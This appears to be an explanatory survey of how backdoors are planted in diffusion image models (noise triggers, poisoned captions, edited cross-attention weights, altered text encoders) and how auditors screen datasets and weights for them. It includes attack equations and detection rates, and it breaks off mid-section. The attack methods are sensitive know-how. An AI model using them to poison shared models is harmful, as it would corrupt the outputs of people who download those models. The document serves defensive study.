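# Detecting backdoors in diffusion models from training data and weights

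## How diffusion models are trained and backdoored

A diffusion model is a generative model, usually of images, that learns to remove noise. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, the best-known openly released example, generates images from text prompts. Most people download a checkpoint (a model's weights saved at one point in training) from a sharing site such as Hugging Face rather than train a model from scratch, and many then train it further on their own images.

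A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. A backdoored diffusion model generates ordinary images of ordinary quality unless it receives the trigger, which makes it produce the attacker's target. The target may be a fixed image, a swapped object, a change of style or, in backdoors built to leak data, a private training image. The trigger may be in the starting noise (a noise trigger) or in the text prompt (a prompt trigger). Anyone who screens a dataset or a checkpoint must look for a statistical trace of the backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target. The traces that exist depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which in turn depends on how diffusion models learn.

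### Training and sampling

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the formulation on which the early backdoor attacks build, usually shortened to DDPM. One half of it involves no learning. The forward process destroys a training image x₀ by adding Gaussian noise over T steps, and a single formula gives the result at any step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

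Here ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance one at every pixel. The number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t rises, on a schedule the designer sets in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, over which the variance of the noise added at each step grew from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the image's weight √ᾱₜ is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, leaving almost nothing but noise centred on zero.

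The other half is a neural network, usually a U-Net (an image network that shrinks its input to a coarse summary and expands it again), which learns to estimate the noise. Training repeats one small exercise many times. The training program draws an image, a random step t and a noise sample ε, mixes them by the formula above, and asks the network for an estimate ε̂ of the noise in the mixture. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

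L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

E denotes the average over images, steps and noise draws. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at step T and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the network's estimate, rescales the result and adds back a little fresh noise z, except at the last step:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

In this formula, αₜ is one minus the noise variance of step t, ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to t, and σₜ sets the size of the fresh noise. Generating a picture in a thousand steps is slow. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the common remedy, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), which keeps the same training loss but skips steps during generation. DDIM usually also leaves out the fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt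 fully determine the picture.

### Text prompts and adapters

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, an autoencoder that compresses images into a smaller "latent" form, and a U-Net that denoises images in that form. The text encoder, taken from the CLIP model, turns the prompt into a set of vectors c, the text embedding, which enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, two matrices project the embedding into keys, K = Wₖc, and values, V = Wᵥc. The layer compares every location of the partly denoised image with the keys and mixes in the values whose keys match. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that prompts with similar projections yield similar images, which makes these two matrices an obvious place to tamper.

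Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing checkpoint on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a learned correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, while a rank-4 correction to it holds 6,144, about one per cent as many. People share adapters as small separate files. Loading one changes a model's behaviour, as full fine-tuning does, but the file contains only the change, which is an advantage for an auditor.

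### Poisoned images and captions

The least privileged attacker contributes data but does not control the training. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied how much harm such an attacker can do in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. They stamped a small pattern on images from many classes, captioned them all as one chosen class (for instance, "A photo of a garbage truck"), left the real garbage truck images unchanged, and trained with the standard loss. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker alters or adds, was 10 per cent. They then generated 1,000 images from the garbage-truck prompt with Stable Diffusion. Of these, 54 per cent showed the pattern and the wrong subject. Another 19.4 per cent showed a garbage truck with the pattern, although no garbage truck in the training set had it, and 26.1 per cent were normal.

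Pan and colleagues call the stamped pattern a trigger, following the older literature on image classifiers. In work on generators, the trigger is the input that activates the misbehaviour, which here is the caption. Because any user might type that caption, the attack is closer to corrupting a concept than to planting a secret trigger. An attacker who wants a secret trigger can add a chosen word or character to the poisoned captions. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) presents BadT2I, a family of such attacks that insert a patch of pixels, replace one object with another, or apply a style to the whole image. Despite the title, BadT2I requires more than poisoned data, and Pan and colleagues list it among the attacks that also alter the training objective.

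### Training that shifts the noise

A noise trigger requires more control. Under the standard loss, the training program always draws noise centred on zero, whatever images an outsider has contributed, so no training example ever ties an unusual starting noise to a target. An attacker who wants that tie has to change the training itself. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, did so with an attack named BadDiffusion. In their scenario a user downloads a checkpoint from a third party, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the quality is as advertised. The attacker, who trained or fine-tuned the checkpoint, has run a second forward process alongside the normal one:

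x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · x′₀ + ρₜ · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The target image x′₀ fades at the same rate as an ordinary training image would, and the noise ε is the same as before. The only addition to the clean formula is ρₜ · r, where r is an image carrying the trigger. In BadDiffusion, r is a clean training image with a pattern such as a grey box or a pair of glasses stamped on it. The weight ρₜ is the amount of r in the mixture at step t. BadDiffusion sets it to 1 − √ᾱₜ, which grows from almost zero at the first step to about 0.72 halfway and 0.99 at the end of Ho and colleagues' schedule. The process therefore ends in noise centred on r instead of on zero.

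The network therefore learns to turn noise centred on zero into ordinary images and noise centred on r into the target. Several detectors search for this shift in the noise distribution, some of them by trigger inversion, an optimisation that looks for an input pattern that behaves like the planted trigger. The shift also appears in the network's output. On poisoned examples, the network learns to output the noise plus a fraction of r, so the sampler subtracts the trigger along with the noise, step by step.

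Two attacks from 2023 vary the same equation. In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) make the trigger term grow as √(1 − ᾱₜ) and shrink the random noise by a constant factor, so triggered noise differs from clean noise in both its centre and its spread. The trigger is either a whole image blended faintly into the noise or a patch in one corner. They tested three kinds of target on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. When the target was a class in the training data, the attack success rate (the share of triggered generations that match the target) reached 96.9 per cent on CelebA. For a class outside the training data, it stayed above 98 per cent. For a single fixed image, the mean squared error between output and target was of the order of 0.0001.

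In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) left ρₜ free to suit other noise schedules and samplers, and added prompt triggers that work with an unmodified text encoder. They also found that BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers such as DDIM, because those samplers need the network to return a larger share of r than BadDiffusion trains it to return. An auditor who tests with only one sampler can therefore miss a backdoor that works with another. Sources disagree on whether these attacks need a special sampler. Pan and colleagues' comparison marks BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as altering the sampling process, but BadDiffusion runs the ordinary DDPM sampler from a different starting point, and VillanDiffusion uses off-the-shelf samplers. Only TrojDiff specifies a modified sampler for triggered inputs.

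None of this requires changing the files on disk. In TrojDiff's attack on a class already in the data, the training program picks that class's images out of each ordinary batch and adds noise to them a second time, with the shift. VillanDiffusion stores each data point as a clean image with two loss weights, one for the clean objective and one for the backdoor, and the program adds the trigger while it runs. The poisoning rate then measures how many examples go through the backdoor loss, not how many files the attacker has altered. Chou and colleagues found a rate of 5 per cent sufficient for BadDiffusion, and at that rate every image and caption in the stored dataset may be genuine. An auditor who finds such a dataset clean has therefore learned little about whether the model has a noise trigger.

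Chou and colleagues wrote in VillanDiffusion that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models. Pan and colleagues' results with garbage trucks are evidence against that as a general claim, but it appears to hold for noise triggers.

### Edited weights and altered text encoders

Some attacks need no image data. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), one of the earliest attacks on text-to-image models, alters only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. The attacker makes two copies of the encoder, freezes one and trains the other. The trained copy learns to give any prompt containing the trigger the same embedding that the frozen copy gives a prompt chosen by the attacker, and to keep the original embeddings for all other prompts. Training uses ordinary English text and takes less than two minutes per backdoor. The trigger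 can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, which looks the same to a reader but has a different character code. The trigger makes the model either follow a fixed description instead of the user's prompt or add an attribute, such as a style, to what the user asked for.

EvilEdit inserts a backdoor without training. It solves for new matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ, as close as possible to the old ones, that project the trigger phrase to where the old ones projected the target phrase. A single consumer graphics card can compute the exact solution in under a second. A further constraint protects the separate words of the trigger, so that "beautiful cat" can become a trigger while "beautiful" and "cat" keep their meanings. The edit changes 2.2 per cent of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 100 per cent, and up to 90 per cent after 1,500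 further steps of full fine-tuning, so a buyer cannot count on later training to remove the backdoor. For a trigger that amounts to one embedding vector, the algebra implies that the new matrix differs from the old by a matrix of rank one. Someone inspecting the weights can look for this low-rank change, which is similar to the change a LoRA adapter makes.

These attacks were all published between 2022 and 2024, and later work has mostly addressed their weaknesses. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that earlier prompt triggers rely on text that no person would write. *REDEditing* (2025) builds on EvilEdit's approach and adds a constraint that protects unrelated knowledge from the edit, which reduces side effects and makes the backdoor harder to notice. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against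 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also modifies the cross-attention layers but ties the backdoor to a meaning instead of a fixed string, so a search for one suspicious token may find nothing. *STEDiff* reports that the fine-tuning used to create earlier backdoors contains a good deal of redundancy, which suggests that attackers can succeed with less fine-tuning.

### What each method can leave behind

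The table lists the traces that each method of planting a backdoor can leave, though an attacker may suppress some of them.

| How the attacker plants the backdoor | Trace in the dataset | Trace in the weights | Trace in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image-caption pairs with normal training | A repeated pattern; captions that do not fit their images | A change spread through the trained layers, hard to tell from honest fine-tuning | The chosen caption brings up wrong subjects or the stamped pattern |
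| Changed training with a noise trigger (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion) | Possibly none; at most copies of the target or images from a foreign class | A change in the denoising network | Noise centred on the trigger leads to the target image or class, whatever the random part |
| Changed training with a prompt trigger (BadT2I, VillanDiffusion) | Trigger text in captions, unless the program inserts it during training | A change in the denoising network; the text encoder may be intact | Prompts with the trigger give the target image, patch, object or style |
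| Edited cross-attention matrices (EvilEdit) | None | A low-rank difference from the clean model, confined to Wₖ and Wᵥ | The trigger phrase gives the target; its separate words behave normally |
| Altered text encoder (Rickrolling the Artist) | None in the images | A text encoder that differs from the published one; a denoising network that does not | With a fixed target prompt, unrelated prompts get nearly the same embedding once they contain the trigger |

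Tampering with the sampling software leaves no trace in the training data or weights. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a corrupted random number generator steers the generated images while the model file stays identical to the official release.

### What an auditor may hold

How many of these traces anyone can look for depends on access. An auditor may hold one or more of the following.

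- The dataset. This allows a search for repeated patterns, mismatched captions and suspicious duplicates. It cannot reveal a shift that the training program applied as it ran.
- The checkpoint. The auditor can read the weights as numbers, and can also run the model with any starting noise and any prompt.
- A clean base model from which the checkpoint descends. Subtracting one set of weights from the other isolates everything that happened in between, honest fine-tuning included. With a LoRA adapter the subtraction is already done.
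- Only the outputs, for instance through a web service. The auditor can vary the prompt and compare the images but usually has no say over the starting noise, which puts noise triggers largely out of reach.

In VillanDiffusion's scenario, the user has the checkpoint and part of the clean training data, but the attacker keeps the training program. Only that program would directly expose a noise trigger.

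### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

A detector flags items, which may be images, whole models or single inputs. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Each rate is of little use without the other, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever passes a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates poisoned items from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every poisoned item ranks above every clean one. A high AUROC does not show how many errors a detector makes at the threshold used in practice.

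The attack success rate measures the attack rather than the detector, and its reliability depends on the rule for what counts as a match. This rule is easy to set when the target is one fixed image, and Chou and colleagues compute the mean squared error between the output and the target. It is much harder to set when the target is a style or an added attribute. Struppek and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot easily describe a backdoored text-to-image model, because the model's behaviour is more a matter of quality. They instead measure how much more similar the embeddings of different prompts become once each contains the trigger.

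The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality. A separate image-recognition network turns a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones into feature vectors, and FID is the distance between the two sets' means and covariances. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. The value depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scores 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Users in the scenarios above would rely on FID to decide whether to accept a checkpoint, but it is a poor way to detect backdoors. In Pan and colleagues' experiment on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the normally trained model had an FID of 22.91 and the two poisoned ones had 22.88 and 22.94 on prompts outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, one of the poisoned models had a better FID than the clean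 one.

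## Screening the training data

An auditor who has the dataset can start screening it before anyone trains on it. The checks that take the least computation need only the images and captions, while those that take the most need a model trained on the suspect set. All of them search for poison in the files, so none can detect a noise trigger that the training program adds as it runs. Researchers developed several of these checks for image classifiers, where each training image has one label from a short list. Images with free-text captions have no such labels, so some checks cannot run until the auditor finds another way to group the images.

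### Near-duplicate images

A near-duplicate search turns each image into a feature vector and computes the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors a and b:

s = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the images have little in common. Researchers often use the SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) network, which recognises altered copies of a picture, and usually treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of copying.

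Poison may raise these scores because diffusion models tend to memorise repeated images, which gives an attacker a reason to include copies. Pan and colleagues tested this by stamping their trigger on images that already had duplicates in the set. On Caltech15, a set of 15 object classes with 200 photographs each, this raised the share of generated images with the trigger and the wrong subject from 69.6 to 73.5 per cent, at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. On ImageNette the share rose only from 54.0 to 54.5 per cent. Duplicates take little compute to find and are worth inspecting, especially when copies of one picture have different captions, but an attacker loses little by avoiding them.

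*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents SilentBadDiffusion, an attack designed to evade copy detection. The attacker owns a picture and wants someone else's model to reproduce it, so that they can sue for copyright infringement. They keep the picture itself out of the dataset, but split it into about five visual elements and place each one in multiple new images with accurate captions. A model fine-tuned on these images learns each element separately, and reassembles the picture when a prompt lists all of them.

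The attacker also discards any poisoned image that resembles the target too closely. For 400 pictures from a Pokémon dataset, the closest poisoned image had an average SSCD similarity score of 0.44 against the target, while the closest clean image had 0.49. Even an auditor who knew the target and sorted the dataset by SSCD similarity to it would find the first poisoned image at about 18th place, or about 74th using CLIP features.

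Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an average of 118 poisoned images mixed with varying numbers of clean ones, then generated 100 images per target with the trigger prompt. With 5,000 clean images, 25 per cent of the outputs scored above 0.5 for similarity to the target. With 60,000 clean images, poisoned images made up 0.2 per cent of the data, and 1.13 per cent of the outputs passed that threshold. Even this low rate could matter in a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may need only one matching image.

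The attack uses 118 images and about five elements, so each element appears in roughly 24 images. A search that compared parts of images instead of whole ones might find this repetition, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a search.

### Agreement between image and caption

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. The CLIP score of a training pair is the cosine similarity of its two vectors. Dataset builders already use this score to discard pairs with bad captions. LAION-400M, for example, consists of image-text pairs that passed a CLIP filter.

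Poisoned images with wrong captions should score low. In Pan and colleagues' attack, every poisoned image has a caption that describes something else, so there is a mismatch for the filter to detect. The filter fails when the attacker uses accurate captions.

Nightshade, published in 2024, is a tool for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. It makes small changes to the pixels of a correctly captioned picture so that a diffusion model learns the wrong content for the caption, for example cats for "dog". In the tests published with it, an alignment filter with a 10 per cent false positive rate caught 89 per cent of crudely mislabelled pairs but only 47 per cent of Nightshade's. Removing the Nightshade pairs it caught reduced the attack's success by less than 4 per cent. This is probably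 because the filter and the diffusion model extract different features from an image, so a change that misleads one may barely affect the other. Recaptioning the images automatically helped little, because the new captions often named the poisoned concept again.

Nightshade also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model released after it, in October 2024. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used Nightshade as a baseline on this model for six concepts. The attacker's concept appeared in 52 to 94 per cent of the images generated from trigger prompts, depending on the concept.

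Newer poisons are even harder for a CLIP filter to detect. The captions in SilentBadDiffusion describe their images accurately. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) blends a small logo into existing images and keeps the original captions, which changed the CLIP score by 0.008 on average. An attacker concerned about even that change could start with images that have high scores. A CLIP filter therefore tests for mislabelling, and a clean result rules out only the cruder attacks.

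### Distance from the clean data

An outlier score needs no captions. The auditor computes feature vectors for a trusted set of clean images, finds their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far each suspect vector x lies from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance D allows for the fact that features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose there were only two features, scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the clean images, with a correlation of 0.8. For an image with features (a, b), the formula becomes:

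D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

An image at (2, 2) has D² = 4.4. An image at (1, −1) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its D² is 10, because the two features rarely have opposite signs in clean images. If the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution, 1 per cent of clean images have a D² above 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 flags the image at (1, −1) but not the one at (2, 2).

A poisoned image at (1, 0) has a D² of 2.8, which is higher than that of 75 per cent of clean images but far below the threshold. If every poisoned image had this score, the AUROC would be 0.75, and the detector would catch none of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

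Duan and colleagues also found that people rarely noticed poisoned images in preference data, which developers use to adjust a model after its main training. Each item in this data contains a prompt, an image that annotators preferred and one that they rejected. The attack, BadReward, changes the preferred image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The image still fits the prompt, but the image encoder used in training places it close to pictures containing the attacker's concept, such as blood for "traffic accident". Annotators label the altered image honestly, so the data contains no false labels. In a blind test with 120 pairs and three annotators per pair, people preferred the altered image in 91.7 per cent of pairs and flagged 0.8 per cent as anomalous. When 2 per cent of the data was poisoned, the concept appeared in up to 96.9 per cent of the images generated from trigger prompts.

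Duan and colleagues tried six scores for detecting this poison. Two were Mahalanobis distances, one computed on the preferred image's features and the other on the difference between the two images' features. Two came from Isolation Forest, a method that splits the data at random and treats items that end up alone after few splits as outliers. The other two used a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) trained on clean data, which they expected to give the altered image a low score.

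| Score | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation Forest, difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
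| Small reward gap between the images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The scores that give a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.808 detect only 6.4 per cent of the poisoned pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, which is too few to be of much use. The AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. An auditor of a large dataset has to work at rates below 1 per cent, which make up only a hundredth of that range. Most of the poisoned images scored higher than the typical clean image, which raises the AUROC, but lower than the highest-scoring clean images, which set the threshold. In a set of 45,000 pairs with 2 per cent poison, the 1 per cent threshold would remove about 58 of the 900 poisoned pairs and about 440 clean ones.

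Even the score of 0.808 may be too high. The poisoned images all came from one generator, Flux.1, while the clean ones came from a mix of 18, so Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may have partly recognised the generator rather than the poisoning. Isolation Forest did worse than chance, tending to rank poisoned images as more normal than clean ones.

Other outlier scores did no better against Nightshade. Flagging the pairs with the highest training loss caught 47 per cent of the poison at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, because clean web data also contain many odd pairs that are hard to learn. An outlier test on training gradients (the weight changes that each example would cause) caught less than 32 per cent at the same false positive rate.

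Wang and colleagues plot the features of SilentBadDiffusion's poisoned images and clean images in two dimensions, and the two groups mix together. This is limited evidence that the poison blends in, because points that overlap in two dimensions may lie apart in the full feature space. They did not run an outlier detector.

### Spectral signatures and clustering

Mahalanobis distance needs clean data for comparison, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a split within the suspect data. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes how the latter two begin, by training a model on the suspect set, running every example through it and recording the activations of an inner layer. If the model has learned the trigger, poisoned examples should produce different activations from genuine examples with the same label.

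To compute a spectral signature, the auditor takes all examples with one label, subtracts the mean activation from each to get ãᵢ, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector). The score of example i is:

sᵢ = (ãᵢ · v)²

If a share q of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned and clean means are a distance d apart, the gap adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance along the line between them. When this is large compared with the ordinary variation in the class, v points along that line and the poisoned examples get high scores. When q or d is small, v follows a difference unrelated to the poisoning, such as that between indoor and outdoor photographs. The method also needs a cut-off score, and *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) points out that the defender has to guess the poisoning rate to set it.

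Activation clustering reduces the same activations to a few dimensions, divides each class into two groups with the k-means algorithm and flags the smaller one as suspicious. K-means produces two groups even when the class contains no poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) therefore flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35 per cent of the class, and notes that this still leaves some false positives on clean data.

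The published results come from models other than diffusion models, and they are mixed:

- On image classifiers, *PiDAn* (2022) found that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poison from an ImageNet dataset and less than 30 per cent from a set of traffic signs. The backdoors survived retraining on what was left.
- At a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent, neither method separated poisoned from clean images in the classifiers that *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) examined.
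- *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) reports a complete failure of activation clustering on CIFAR-10. Within the target class it flagged every clean image and missed 56.6 per cent of the poisoned ones.
- On language models that complete program code, *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* had more success with spectral signatures. For all but one of its attacks, discarding 2 per cent of the training data removed more than half of the poison.

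A search found no tests of either method on a diffusion model's training data. Duan and colleagues did not try spectral signatures on BadReward, because the method assumes that poisoned examples are mislabelled. To adapt the methods, an auditor would have to replace the labels, perhaps with groups of similar captions, and choose a noise level at which to record the activations.

Even where captions form neat classes, the rule that treats the smaller group as poisoned can fail. In Pan and colleagues' attack on Caltech15, the target class was binoculars. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, they stamped the trigger on 280 of the 2,800 other photographs and captioned them as binoculars, alongside 200 genuine photographs of binoculars. Poisoned images then made up 58 per cent of those with that caption, so even if clustering had separated the two groups perfectly, the rule would have flagged the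 genuine photographs as poisoned.

### Repetition across the whole set

Some poison becomes obvious only when many images are compared. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures of a toy in various places, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every image they generated, even for a prompt such as "a cozy campfire scene". Because the captions didn't account for the toy, the model learned it as part of pictures in general. Their method, Silent Branding, applies the same effect to a logo, which an automatic procedure blends into objects in the training images, in matching colours and style.

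The researchers poisoned 3,000 images from a Midjourney collection and a set of 78 tarot cards, using eight invented logos. Human participants each judged 25 poisoned and 25 original images one at a time, knowing that some might have been manipulated, and seldom picked out the poisoned ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rejected the poisoned images about as often as the originals. Both the participants and GPT-4o easily spotted logos that had simply been pasted on.

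This stealth requires a high poisoning rate. When a quarter of the Midjourney set was poisoned, the logo appeared in 10.5 per cent of the images generated without a trigger in the prompt. When the whole set was poisoned, it appeared in 45 per cent. Using a trigger greatly reduces the poisoning rate needed. With the phrase "4K, high quality" added only to the captions of poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5 per cent put the logo in 45.5 per cent of the images generated with that phrase.

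Because the signal is repetition, the natural statistic is the number of images containing a region that closely matches a region in another image, compared with the number in similar data known to be clean. Jang and colleagues used a simpler method, showing GPT-4o several images together and asking about the whole set. Once GPT-4o had detected the logo in one image, it also detected it in later ones. Joining four images into one picture also often exposed the logo, though not in every poisoned image. They give examples but no detection or false positive rates, and they describe the method as too expensive for large sets. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models may do better on both single images and sets.

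A less demanding method would be to adapt the attackers' own software. To check whether an image contains the logo, the software finds every region that looks like a logo and compares its features with those of a reference picture. An auditor has no reference picture but could compare the regions with one another and look for an unusually large group of similar ones. This would also turn up watermarks, artists' signatures and the printed borders of tarot cards, so someone would have to look through the groups. Jang and colleagues did not test this method.

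A second model, trained on images generated by a poisoned one, also produced the logo. Someone can therefore share a poisoned dataset of synthetic images without intending any harm.

Few tests use current diffusion data. A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that measured the error rates of duplicate search, CLIP filtering, outlier distance or clustering on an ordinary diffusion fine-tuning set. The BadReward audit comes closest, but it concerns preference data.

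### Searching generated images instead

The most compute-intensive check is to train a diffusion model on the suspect set and look for the trigger in its outputs. Pan and colleagues found that the trigger appeared in a larger share of a model's outputs than of the poisoned set it was trained on, which they call trigger amplification.

The increase in images with the trigger is smaller when measured against the training images for the same caption than against the overall poisoning rate. On Caltech15 at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, 94 per cent of the images generated for the binoculars caption had the trigger, but so did 58 per cent of the training images with that caption, because the poison was concentrated there. At a rate of 5 per cent, the share rose from 41 per cent in training to 90 per cent in generation. On ImageNette at 10 per cent, it rose from about 47 per cent (if the classes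 are equal in size) to 73 per cent.

Amplification also occurred at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Below about 5 per cent, most triggered images showed the right subject with the pattern stamped on it, while the wrong subject became more common from 5 per cent upwards. An auditor who checks only whether generated images match their prompts could therefore miss a lightly poisoned set.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether three detectors built for classifiers find the trigger more easily in generated images than in training images. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the classifier's output, since the trigger alone can be enough to preserve it. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. FCT measures how much the image's features change when the image is transformed. They used two triggers, a small black-and-white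 square and a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image. The table gives the AUROC on ImageNette, first for the training images and then for the generated ones.

| Detector and trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation, square | 0.966 → 0.972 | 0.956 → 0.970 | 0.948 → 0.983 |
| Cognitive Distillation, faint picture | 0.553 → 0.581 | 0.561 → 0.766 | 0.584 → 0.723 |
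| STRIP, square | 0.828 → 0.862 | 0.852 → 0.942 | 0.874 → 0.923 |
| STRIP, faint picture | 0.819 → 0.834 | 0.873 → 0.990 | 0.859 → 0.971 |
| FCT, square | 0.928 → 0.954 | 0.895 → 0.920 | 0.925 → 0.947 |
| FCT, faint picture | 0.675 → 0.712 | 0.692 → 0.797 | 0.702 → 0.799 |

The AUROC rose in all 54 comparisons across three datasets. On ImageNette the gains were at most 0.037 at 1 per cent and reached 0.205 at 5 per cent. But the largest gain, from 0.551 to 0.803, came at 1 per cent on Caltech15. Pan and colleagues give no detection rates at fixed false positive rates, and the BadReward audit showed that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold.

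All three detectors also need a classifier trained on the suspect set, which again requires labels. A positive result concerns generated images, so it shows the auditor what the trigger looks like but does not identify the files to delete. The auditor must then search the training images for the trigger.

Training took about 24 hours on four Nvidia A6000 graphics cards, and generating the images took up to three hours on one card. That is a lot of computation for a screening test, but for someone who planned to train on the dataset anyway, only the generation and the search would be extra work. The prompts should come from the dataset's captions, so that any trigger words in them can take effect. Sampler settings also affect the result. Pan and colleagues saw more triggers when they increased the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the sampler follows the prompt, and fewer when they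 used a sampler that adds more randomness.

Models do not always generate poisoned content more often than it appears in their training data. In Silent Branding, the logo appeared in 45 per cent of generated images when every training image contained it, and in 10.5 per cent when a quarter did. Jang and colleagues' detector may have missed some logos, but on these figures the model generated the logo less often than the dataset contained it. For this kind of poison, the training images are a better place to search than the generated ones.

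## Inspecting the weights without running the model

An auditor who has a model but not its training data can still examine the values of its weights. This does not require guessing the trigger or generating images, so it could suit a sharing site that has to check thousands of files. It works only if planting a backdoor changes the weights in a way that training without one does not.

Weight inspection usually examines the update ΔW, the change that training made to a weight matrix. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product BA, and for a full checkpoint, it is the difference from the clean base model.

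### Size and concentration

Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, which its singular value decomposition lists in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and produces output along one direction u. The singular value σ is the piece's strength. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces per matrix.

The size of an update is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. A large matrix tends to have a larger norm simply because it has more entries. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries corrects for this and gives the size of a typical entry:

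n = √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / √(d_in · d_out)

Here d_in and d_out are the matrix's two dimensions. Concentration is a separate matter of how unevenly the pieces share the total. If πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) is the share of piece j, the spectral entropy is:

H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + πᵣ ln πᵣ)

The entropy is zero when there is only one piece and reaches its maximum, ln r, when all r pieces are equally strong. The participation ratio estimates how many pieces matter, from 1 to r. A common form is:

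P = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σᵣ⁴)

Suppose two rank-4 updates to a 768 by 768 matrix have these invented singular values:

| | Spread out: 5, 5, 5, 5 | Concentrated: 9, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Size-normalised norm | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The two updates are the same size, so a detector that uses only norms cannot tell them apart, but one that uses concentration can. Doubling every singular value in either column would double the norms and leave the last three rows unchanged.

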